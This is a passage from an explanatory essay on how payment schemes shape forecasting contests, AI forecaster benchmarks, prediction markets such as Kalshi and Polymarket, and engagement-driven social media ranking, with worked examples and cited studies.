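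This reduces the prize problem but doesn't remove it, because squaring still rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 100 earns 10,000 units of prize, while an even chance of 50 or 150 earns 12,500 on average. With more independent questions, luck accounts for less of a good forecaster's total, and the bonus for gambling matters less. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions, and it can give less weight to closely related questions.

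It is less clear whether Good Judgment Open has changed the rule that Sempere and Lawsen criticised. Good Judgment's 2021 answer concerned its in-house platform, but people compete to become superforecasters on Good Judgment Open, its public one.

### Contests that reward the truth

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so for some beliefs a dishonest report must do as well as the honest one.

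Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and her chance then rises or falls according to how her score compares with the average of the others:

chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the others' average score).

Here a score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecaster's report affects only her own score in this formula, and that score is proper, so she maximises her chance of winning by reporting what she believes. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believed 80% and faced a rival at 90% would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she reported 80% and 49.9% if she reported 91%.

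The drawback, as those figures also show, is that accuracy barely affects who wins. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even the best of 100 forecasters has at most a 2% chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for independent events, in which each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

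The lottery may need many events. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that the number needed grows much faster with the number of entrants than it does in an ordinary contest where everyone forecasts honestly. They know of no meaningful competition that has used either this lottery or a later design that adds random noise to the choice of winner. Organisers evidently prefer contests in which the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner.

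Srinivasan and colleagues' own alternative leaves out the lottery. It scores each person against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions instead of against the outcome, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Scoring against the outcome can make a sensible forecast look terrible, such as a forecast of 6% for an event that had a 5% chance and happened anyway. On real forecasting data, the new method predicted how people would do on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that it makes honesty the best strategy, and it may undervalue a forecaster who knows something that none of the others know.

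Under all these designs, forecasters still have a reason to withhold evidence from their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying people partly for the accuracy of the whole group, so that sharing evidence raises everyone's reward. This works only if the payment depends directly on accuracy, because using the score to divide a fixed prize removes the incentive to cooperate. Without a fixed prize, however, the organisers can't know in advance how much they will owe.

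### AI forecasters

Developers now enter language models in forecasting contests and compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions scored the same way. A high rank can work like a prize because it brings attention and makes people more likely to use the model. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can reward gambling, especially when one event affects many answers.

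A tournament could include 20 questions that all resolve yes if one party wins an evenly balanced election and no if it loses. An honest model forecasts 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that treats one party's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, so it beats every honest rival half the time. If the 20 questions were independent coin tosses, a model that guessed with full confidence would beat the honest score less than 1% of the time. Adding questions therefore reduces the advantage of overconfidence only if they are about different things, and political and economic questions from the same year are often about the same things.

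This can happen without any intent on the model's part. If developers test many models with different biases, one that happened to be overconfident in the right direction is likely to come top. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gain in this way, because their forecasts are often inconsistent from one question to the next. They recommend testing models over several separate periods, since a model that is lucky on one election is unlikely to be lucky in every period.

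AI models can copy the crowd too. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, has used human crowd forecasts as the standard for questions that haven't yet resolved. A model that can look up the current market price could match that standard without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

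Rescaling a score can remove the incentive to forecast honestly, as a 2026 change to ForecastBench shows. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the benchmark adopted a "Brier Index" as its main figure, a rescaled Brier score that leaves the rankings unchanged. The institute first said that because the index always moves in step with the Brier score, it was strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. It withdrew the claim in March. That reasoning fails because the square root of a single Brier score also moves in step with it, yet a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely would get the lowest average square root by reporting 100%.

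## Prediction markets: what trading fees do to questions and traders

Traders on a prediction market pay one another, unlike forecasters in a tournament, who are paid by the organiser. When a one-dollar contract trades at 60 cents, the buyer puts up 60 cents and the seller 40, and whoever is right takes the dollar. Because one trader's gain is the other's loss, the exchange's fee leaves the traders as a group with less money than they started with.

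### Who pays for the information

Good forecasts often require research, and a trader who does research must recover the cost from other traders. Suppose an analyst spends $1,000 and learns that an event has a 70% chance of happening when its contract trades at 60 cents. Each contract she buys at that price earns her an average of 10 cents, so she must buy 10,000 of them to cover her costs. The people who sell them to her will lose $1,000 on average. If nobody is willing to make that losing trade, she has no reason to do the research.

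*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) summarises a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that prices can't be perfectly informative when information is costly to acquire. If a price already reflected everything research could reveal, nobody could profit from doing the research, so nobody would do it. Some mispricing therefore has to remain for informed traders to profit from.

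Informed traders can profit from several kinds of people. Uninformed traders, who trade on a hunch or for fun, lose money without meaning to. Hedgers accept a small average loss, as they would with insurance. Suppose an importer would lose $10,000 if a tariff took effect, and the tariff has a 30% chance. She could buy 10,000 contracts at 32 cents, each paying $1 if it takes effect. She expects to lose $200 on the contracts, but their payout would cover her loss from the tariff. A sponsor who wants a forecast can also subsidise the trading.

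In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that prediction markets rely too much on gamblers. Buterin is an investor in Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. According to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026), he divided participants into "smart traders" and "money losers" and said that most of the losers are now retail gamblers. He saw nothing morally wrong with taking the losers' money, but he worried that a platform that depends on them will end up encouraging them to trade badly.

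Buterin wanted hedgers to replace gamblers. An AI model on each person's device would analyze their spending and buy contracts tied to the regional prices of what they buy. The contracts would pay out more if food or housing became more expensive. He had pointed out the previous August that most prediction markets pay no interest, which discourages hedgers because their money earns nothing while they wait for the outcome.

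The source of the money affects which questions traders research, so gambling pays mostly for forecasts of whatever people gamble on. The importer's $200 rewards people who know about tariffs. When fans lose money on a basketball game, it goes to traders who know about basketball, and none of it goes to anyone studying inflation.

### How Kalshi earns its fees

Kalshi gets most of its income from takers. A *maker* posts an offer to trade at a certain price, and a *taker* accepts an offer that someone has already posted. According to the formula that Kalshi filed with its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a taker who trades C contracts at a price of P dollars pays

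fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P),

rounded up to the next cent. The website River Markets lists the same 7% rate for mid-2026, and a rate of 1.75% for makers. Makers often pay less than that, because Kalshi charges them only in some markets and gives many of them rebates.

This table shows the fees a taker pays to buy 100 contracts. 0xinsider matched them to Kalshi's February 2026 schedule. The last column is the fee divided by the total price of the contracts.

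| Price of a contract | Fee on 100 contracts | Cost of the contracts | Fee as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.63 | $10 | 6.3% |
| 30 cents | $1.47 | $30 | 4.9% |
| 50 cents | $1.75 | $50 | 3.5% |
| 70 cents | $1.47 | $70 | 2.1% |
| 90 cents | $0.63 | $90 | 0.7% |

Kalshi earns nearly three times as much on a contract at 50 cents as on one at 10 or 90 cents. O'Boyle found that fees tend to be a larger share of trading volume on sports markets because many games are close to even. On a long-odds bet, such as a 10-cent contract, the buyer pays a small fee, but it is a large share of the money she is risking, as the last column shows.

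The expression P × (1 − P) also appeared in the Brier score, where it measured how uncertain an event is. Kalshi therefore earns most per contract when the outcome is hardest to guess, which fits its stated purpose reasonably well. But the fee doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the answer or how long it takes to arrive. Someone who puts $50 on a question with even odds that takes 90 days to settle pays $1.75. If she instead puts $50 on a different game with even odds every day, she pays $157.50 over the same period. An exchange that relies on this fee earns most from uncertain questions that settle quickly and can be replaced the next day.

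Fees also make research less profitable. The analyst who stood to gain 10 cents a contract keeps 8.3 cents after the taker fee, so she needs to buy about 12,000 contracts instead of 10,000 to earn the same amount.

Kalshi collected $263.5 million in fees on $22.88 billion of trading in 2025. The share of fees from sports rose to well over 90% in the last four months, during the American football season. Most of the year's other fees came from markets on elections and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

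O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi Makes $430 Million In Fees During World Cup*, reports that Kalshi collected $430.4 million in fees during the 2026 World Cup, from 11 June to 19 July. That was more than it had collected in its whole history up to the Super Bowl in February. About $134 million came from soccer markets and another $74 million from parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part comes true.

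Trading has continued to grow. Kalshi's volume was about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including about $68 billion involving parlays (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). In the 30 days before 20 November, sports and combined bets made up about 85% of volume, while finance and economics together made up less than 1% (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). Investors valued the company at $40 billion that month, up from $11 billion in January (Dawson, 2026, *Kalshi raises $1 billion to continue financial exchange expansion*).

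Kalshi's trading volume is a poor measure of how much money people are risking, because it counts every contract at its face value of one dollar. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that long-shot parlays made up 38% of the $3.01 billion in volume on a record Saturday in September. Buyers staked only $4.1 million on those parlays, about a third of a cent per dollar of their volume. Fees are a better guide to what keeps the exchange running.

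### The claim to be useful

The founders describe the business differently. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said on *60 Minutes* that it is "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Kalshi's co-founders told CBS News their company is more like the stock market than a betting platform, according to Front Office Sports' *Polymarket and Kalshi CEOs Say They're Changing the World*.

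Kalshi's account of what its contracts are for could help determine whether it needs a gambling licence. American states regulate gambling, while the CFTC regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. Kalshi and the CFTC argue that the company's sports contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative, and that federal law therefore prevents states from applying their gambling laws to them.

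K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes how the CFTC's position on gaming contracts has changed. Since 2010 the agency has been able to block contracts on gaming, war, terrorism, assassination and illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2024 it proposed banning gaming contracts altogether. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew that proposal in February 2026, and the agency then drafted a replacement that classes sports contracts as gaming but doesn't ban them.

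The new draft rejects an "economic purpose test", under which a contract had to be useful for hedging or for setting prices in business. Hedging would now be one of several considerations, including whether a contract produces "economically useful or otherwise meaningful information" and whether it promotes responsible innovation. An exchange could therefore defend a contract that nobody uses for hedging by saying that people learn something from its price. The draft was still under consideration in August.

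Judges have disagreed about how much economic purpose the law requires. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found that Kalshi had a reasonable chance of showing that its sports contracts are swaps and that New Jersey can't apply its gambling laws to them. In June a federal judge in Michigan ruled against Polymarket, holding that a swap needs an inherent connection to possible economic consequences, which its sports contracts lacked. In July courts in New York and Wisconsin also ruled against the exchanges or the CFTC, while one in Minnesota ruled in the exchanges' favour. By late November the courts had "gone poorly for prediction markets of late" (Gouker, 2026, *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*), and companies that had rejected state regulation were supporting a bill to introduce it in New York.

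Some businesses do use Kalshi to hedge. In April 2026 an environmental hedge fund traded a contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. Greenlight Commodities, the broker that arranged the trade, told Chernikova that every Kalshi trade it had handled was a genuine hedge. These trades were typically worth $100,000 to $250,000, and Greenlight had about five active trading parties.

Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October, up from $622.7 million in April, but few of them seem to be hedging. The economist Eric Zitzewitz sorted them into firms that post offers and try to balance their books, firms that take the other side of parlays, and firms that profit from small traders' mistakes, such as paying too much for longshots. All of these firms need other traders who are hedging or gambling, and the mix of contracts suggests that those traders are mostly gambling.

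### Who loses the money

*Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, estimates users' losses by comparing what takers paid with what their contracts returned. It covers more than 400 million trades from Kalshi's launch in July 2021 to May 2026 and puts the takers' net loss at $583.5 million. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of that, and complex contracts, including most parlays, for more than $100 million.

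The estimate treats takers as ordinary users and makers as professionals. This is roughly right, but trading firms also accept offers, and ordinary users can post their own in most markets. The figure is also a net total, so it combines the losses of people who lost with the gains of people who won. (One sentence in the article says that money flows from makers to takers, but its own figures show the reverse.)

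According to O'Boyle's figures, takers on Kalshi lost $288 million during the World Cup before fees and almost $720 million after fees. Kalshi collected the difference, about 60% of the total loss, in fees. The other 40% went to makers, the traders whose offers set the prices.

DeNault's point that Kalshi doesn't profit when its customers lose is true of the fee, which takers pay whether they win or lose, but the fee accounted for most of what takers lost that summer. Kalshi also owns a trading firm, Kalshi Trading, which posts offers on the exchange and can take the other side of a customer's bet. Luana Lopes Lara, the company's other co-founder, said in November 2025 that the firm was not profitable. She didn't specify whether she meant its trades or its results after salaries and other costs.

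Parlays have been especially expensive for buyers. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* covers about $7.1 billion of parlay bets since September 2025. The estimated fees and losses together come to about 14 cents per dollar staked. The fees alone were between five and six cents, which matches Kalshi's formula for contracts costing about 20 cents.

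It is less clear whether people do worse on Kalshi than at a bookmaker. The Roosevelt Institute cites a study in which the median user of a sports betting site lost 5% of the money they bet, compared with 8% for the median prediction market user. But the two groups may make different kinds of bets, and someone who buys parlays will tend to lose more wherever she buys them.

New York City Council investigators compared individuals with institutions directly, so they did not have to treat every taker as an ordinary user. In preliminary findings published in November 2026, they reported "highly disproportionate net losses" among individual accounts and young people (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). Tupikova (2026) reported in *NYC Council Says Kalshi Users Aged 18 to 20 Lost $8.9m* that Kalshi users in that age group had lost a net $8.9 million. Kalshi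 had introduced new protections for them in October.

Kalshi has acknowledged that nearly three times as many of its users lose money as make it. Its founders defend the business by saying that traders can profit from what they know. "Everyone is an expert on something," Lopes Lara told CBS News. But traders' gains and losses cancel out before fees, so they can't all profit from their expertise at once. That ratio of losers to winners is roughly what one would expect if a minority of traders know more than the rest, and it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

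Outside researchers now find it harder to check these figures. Kalshi's data partner, Dune, used to publish detailed trading data for free. On 13 May 2026 the news site Sportico used the data to report that retail bettors had lost $117 million on parlays since January. Dune closed the public tables two days later and then offered the data to customers for $40,000. It denied that the article had prompted the change and said it had prepared the new policy beforehand.

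### How accurate the prices are

None of this would count against the founders' claims about truth if the losses produced unusually good forecasts. The best case that they do is the 2024 American election. Through that autumn, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the leading poll-based models did, and critics attributed this to who was trading. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested that criticism with anonymised trading records from Kalshi for the month before the vote, when people traded $338 million on its election markets.

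The critics were right about the traders, of whom 86% were men and half were under 30. But on the national race, Kalshi and three other betting markets without strict limits on stakes had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. The three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as a constant forecast of 50%. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, and it beat the *Economist* and FiveThirtyEight models across nineteen Senate races.

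This evidence is weaker than it looks because it all comes from one election. A national score of about 0.17 corresponds to giving Trump a chance of just under 60%. If Kamala Harris had won, the same prices would have scored about 0.35, and the models would still have scored about 0.25. The state races don't add much independent evidence, since a polling error in one battleground state usually appears in the others, and Trump won all seven. A forecaster who leans the right way once can therefore score well on many questions, as with the AI forecasters whose twenty answers depended on a single election.

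Crane and Strumpf's evidence about how the prices formed is more persuasive. People who made one trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns. Traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume, put 64% of their money on Trump in the main contract and had the best returns. Among people with more than 100 trades, the candidate they backed was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. A small group of very active traders seems to have set the prices, and the political preferences of everyone else had little effect.

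Limits on stakes appear to reduce this advantage. PredictIt, which capped each trader's investment in a contract at $850, scored 0.219, between the other markets and the models. Thin trading may also reduce it. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 in those races and Kalshi scored 0.241. Few people would otherwise publish forecasts for contests like these, so the market did worst where its forecasts might have been most useful.

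*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) cites work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that also found an informed minority on Polymarket, a small group of persistently skilled traders whose trades tend to precede more accurate prices. This is what we would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. It helps explain how a market full of gamblers can still produce sensible probabilities, provided that better-informed people find it worthwhile to bet against them.

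But their corrections are incomplete. Gamblers have long paid too much for longshots and too little for favourites, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. In 588 million Polymarket trades, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost an average of 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while buyers of contracts at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. At that rate of loss, an event trading at 5 cents would have about a 4% chance of happening.

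It is harder to say how much the bias should worry someone reading the prices. The average loss fell to 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted every contract equally. When they first grouped contracts by event, longshots made a profit of 4.1%. Buyers of sports longshots also made money, which is surprising if sports fans are the ones trading carelessly. On Kalshi, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found the same bias and modelled how it differs between makers and takers. Makers who offer long odds are often taking the other side of a gambler's bet, so the bias is one way money can pass from uninformed traders to informed ones.

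An exchange can also report high accuracy while missing the events people care about. In March 2025 Polymarket said that its prices were right 90.4% of the time a month ahead, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. But *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets end in no, so someone who always answered no would be right about three times in four.

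Fan and colleagues looked at 208 wars, strikes and similar events that happened, and checked Polymarket's prices from one day before the first news report of each. Polymarket had correctly predicted 56% of them. It had also predicted all 51 central bank decisions they used for comparison, but traders know the dates of those meetings in advance, and professional economists forecast the results too.

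Many of the misses were about timing. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of a strike at 20% by that date and 75% by the end of the year. Together, the prices showed that traders expected a strike but didn't know when it would come. Someone relying on the first price alone would have felt fairly safe. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about an eighth of the information in such prices concerns timing, and they recommend that Polymarket calculate short-term risks from the prices for all the deadlines.

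### Which forecasts the money buys

Accurate prices are useful only if someone other than a gambler wants to know the answers to the questions being traded. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, tried to count such questions in the magazine Asterisk (2026). He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026. Removing the categories he considered never useful left 13,500. He then used software to sort these by what someone might learn from them, which left 6,797 markets, about 3.5% of the total.

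The largest group, with 2,821 markets and $3.8 billion of trading, tracked risks such as wars, bank failures and measles outbreaks. Schwarz thought these worked fairly well, because newspapers quote the prices and people in shipping and energy can act on them. Markets on government policy attracted $1.42 billion, most of it on a few famous questions such as whether the United States would ban TikTok. Markets that help people interpret economic news attracted $1.25 billion, 85% of it on American interest rates, which other financial markets already forecast.

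Schwarz then tested whether more trading produces better forecasts. In markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, those with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets, he found no statistically significant relationship. This weakens the case of an exchange that earns its fees mainly from short markets but justifies encouraging so much trading by saying it makes prices accurate. Schwarz suggests that experts may need time to arrive, or that a few people betting large sums don't amount to a crowd.

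The boom in sports betting also hasn't led to much more trading on useful questions. Monthly volume on those questions peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026. Kalshi and Polymarket together traded $24.2 billion in April 2026, so useful markets were probably about 2% of the total. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

These figures depend heavily on Schwarz's judgement of which questions are useful. He also runs FutureSearch, a company that offers AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that prediction markets are disappointing. But he describes himself as a long-time optimist about them, and his figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for useful questions to make up most of the trading.

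It is also unclear how much of this the fee has caused. Useful trading has stayed roughly level while sports trading grew enormously, which looks more like the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where the two tasks are independent than the one where they compete. Kalshi listed useful questions soon after it launched in 2021, including weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccination, but these markets averaged only $8,000 of trading each, and no hospital system or health agency adopted them. In one market, traders put the chance that German cases would pass a certain level at 3%. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level.

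Metaculus provides another comparison because it doesn't depend on trading fees. Schwarz says it has published thousands of reliable forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, with very little effect on institutions. So part of the problem is that few organisations want such forecasts enough to use them, and removing the fee wouldn't change that. But the fee does matter when a useful market attracts few traders, because an exchange that earns its money from fees has little reason to keep that market going. A hospital or government that wanted the answer could pay for it directly.

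The fee can also influence how managers write a question. Schwarz complains that Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model cover too short a period to help anyone choose a model, and that they rely on a public ranking based on users' votes. Someone deciding which model to buy would probably prefer a question about performance at a particular kind of work six months from now, but a weekly question gives traders something new to bet on every week.

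### Insiders and disputed outcomes

Large stakes attract people who already know the answer. In August and September 2025, someone made a series of long-shot bets on Kalshi about how videos on a particular YouTube channel would perform, and won nearly all of them. Kalshi investigated and found that the trader was an editor for the channel. The exchange took back $5,397.58 in profits, added a $15,000 penalty and suspended the editor for two years, according to K&L Gates. The CFTC warned that such trading may also break federal law.

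Prosecutors brought a much larger case in April 2026, charging Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, with using classified information to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. According to the indictment, he had helped plan and carry out the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

The total is hard to estimate because suspicious trades can simply be lucky. Mitts and Ofir, whose work Nechepurenko describes, searched Polymarket for unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets, and estimated that these had earned about $143 million in roughly two years. Because they selected for profit, some of the people they flagged may have just guessed well.

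Insiders' trades move prediction market prices towards the right answer, but often too late for anyone else to benefit. In the hours before the February strike on Iran, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts for as little as 10 cents each and made about $1.2 million. Trades made so late gave the public very little warning. Insiders also take money that would otherwise reward research. An analyst who spends weeks studying a conflict will be less willing to post offers if she expects to trade against soldiers who have seen the orders.

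Some traders can influence the outcome as well as know it in advance. In May 2025 a candidate for governor of California appeared in social media videos trading on his own candidacy. Kalshi, whose rules forbid people to bet on outcomes they can influence, fined him and suspended him for five years. In April 2026 the Senate barred its members and their staff from trading on prediction markets. Others may trade to change the displayed probability. K&L Gates cite researchers who warn that politicians or governments could accept losses on their bets to create an impression of momentum, which news organisations would then report as the market's forecast.

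The people who settle a question can also have a stake in it. On Polymarket, someone reports the outcome once it is known, and anyone can dispute the report during a set period. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA then vote on the dispute, as Fan and colleagues describe. This works well when the answer is obvious, but contracts on wars and political deals often depend on what counts as a strike or an agreement. A token holder who has also bet on the question can gain more from one reading of the rules than from another.

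## Recommender systems: how advertising revenue becomes a ranking formula

Most people who scroll through Facebook, TikTok or X pay nothing. Advertisers pay the companies for users' attention. The companies promise that a "For You" page will show each person the posts they want to see, but the recommender system that fills it relies mainly on *engagement*, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

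### From advertisements to a score

Social media companies get the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they need people to see or click on as many advertisements as possible. Suppose a platform shows each user one advertisement a minute and earns half a cent each time. If 100 million people each stay a minute longer every day, it earns another $500,000 a day, so its managers have good reason to set targets for how long people stay and how often they return.

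Engineers pursue such targets by testing different versions of the ranking software on randomly chosen groups of users. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, platforms use these tests to find the versions that best keep people coming back.

The software can't observe whether a single post will bring someone back next week, so it relies on actions it can record immediately. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that a particular user will like a post, reply to it, share it or hide it. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

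score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The model learns the chance of each action from data, but people at the company choose which actions to count and how much weight to give each one. Advertising influences the ranking through these choices, because the formula has no term for money. It also has no term for whether a post is true.

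In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, became the first major platform to publish its ranking weights, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* On 13 August 2026, X released much more of its code and a new set of weights, Slashdot reported in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

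Social Media Today lists the main weights. A like is worth 0.5, a repost 1 and a new follow 4. A reply, a quote or a share by private message is worth 5, and copying the post's link is worth 20. Signs of dislike count against a post: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting.

A hypothetical user follows two accounts, neither of which follows her back. One posts a clear guide to pruning roses, and the other posts that renters are too lazy to save. This table uses X's weights and invented probabilities for how she will respond.

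| Action | Weight | Rose guide: chance | Rose guide: points | Rent post: chance | Rent post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0% | 0 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Mute | −59 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.059 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.095 | | 0.147 |

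The rent post ranks above the rose guide, although she is six times as likely to like the guide. Almost all of the rent post's points come from the chance that she will reply, and an angry correction counts as much as a friendly answer.

Small changes would reverse the result. If the chance that she taps "not interested" doubled to 0.4%, the rent post's score would fall to 0.061 and it would lose. The rose guide would also win if there were a 0.3% chance of her copying its link. A provocative post therefore does well only if it draws replies without leading too many people to tap "not interested", and a useful post that people pass on can beat it.

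*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular user will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. Some people were therefore wrong to conclude from the large penalties that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports need a large weight to have any effect because they are so rare.

The full formula combines about sixty predictions into a total score, which the software then adjusts. For example, it cuts the score by a quarter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and reduces the score of each additional post by the same author. It adds advertisements last, and may move ordinary posts so that the ads appear beside suitable material. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it published.

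### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A company might also use engagement because it seems to be the best available evidence of what people enjoy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants only to make its users happy and judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips whenever it is empty. The guest who ate the chips may wish the host had put the bowl away, though she would probably have welcomed a refill if the bowl had held salad.

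In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgement determines her welfare. She reads a stream of posts, which have three important properties:

- *Value*, v, is the average benefit she gets from a post while her reflective self is still interested.
- *Span*, q, is the chance after each post that her reflective self wants to continue.
- *Moreishness*, p, is the chance that a post appeals to her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

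Each post also costs her W, the benefit she would have got from doing something else. While her reflective self is interested, she reads 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as the posts keep appealing to her impulsive self. She reads another p/(1 − p) posts on average this way, and each costs her W. Altogether,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

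net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Posts on the platform | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.8 | 0 | 5 posts | 5 |
| Moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 posts | 4 |
| Very moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 posts | 1 |
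| Extremely moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 posts | 0 |
| Posts of more lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 posts | 10 |

A session of ten posts can therefore be worth 10 to her or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from its length. If the platform makes its posts more moreish without making them more valuable to her, engagement rises steadily until her benefit reaches zero. Making the posts any more moreish after that causes her to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this helps explain why some of the heaviest users announce they are deleting their accounts.

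Maximising engagement also maximises welfare if the platform can lengthen sessions only by raising value and span together. In practice, moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that value starts at 2 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in moreishness, while span stays at 0.8. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when moreishness reaches 0.5 and sessions average six posts. Beyond that point, longer sessions reduce her benefit, which falls to zero when they average between 13 and 14 posts.

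Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even for a user with no impulsive self. If the platform replaced posts worth 2 with posts worth 1.2, and span rose from 0.8 to 0.9, her sessions would double in length while her benefit fell from 5 to 2.

A platform can therefore serve its users badly with no advertisers involved, because it mistakes long sessions for satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that the pursuit of profit can make this worse. Their model optimistically assumes that people know what an average visit is worth to them and stay away if it harms them. Someone who misjudges this could keep returning despite the harm. Milli and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to use the timing of people's return visits to infer what the reflective self wants, but that would work less well for users who misjudge their visits.

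Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show that maximising engagement can fail users even when they always choose what is best for them. In their model, a platform recommends two items at a time from popular content, which everyone likes moderately, and niche content, which most people dislike and a few love. If those few are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always recommending two popular items, so it never learns who they are. It could instead offer one of each at first, then drop the niche item for people who don't choose it. For a platform that values future visits almost as much as present ones, this raises users' average benefit by about 53% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. The size of the gain depends on a strong assumption that fans of niche content value it far more than popular content, 99 times as much if they are one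 person in a hundred.

### What users say they want

People may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts, so researchers need to separate the effect of the ranking from users' own choices. Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

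The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the tweets ordinarily differ from one another.) They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. People felt somewhat worse about their opponents after reading these tweets.

After seeing the algorithm's choices, readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because a platform that wants people to return might try to put them in a good mood.

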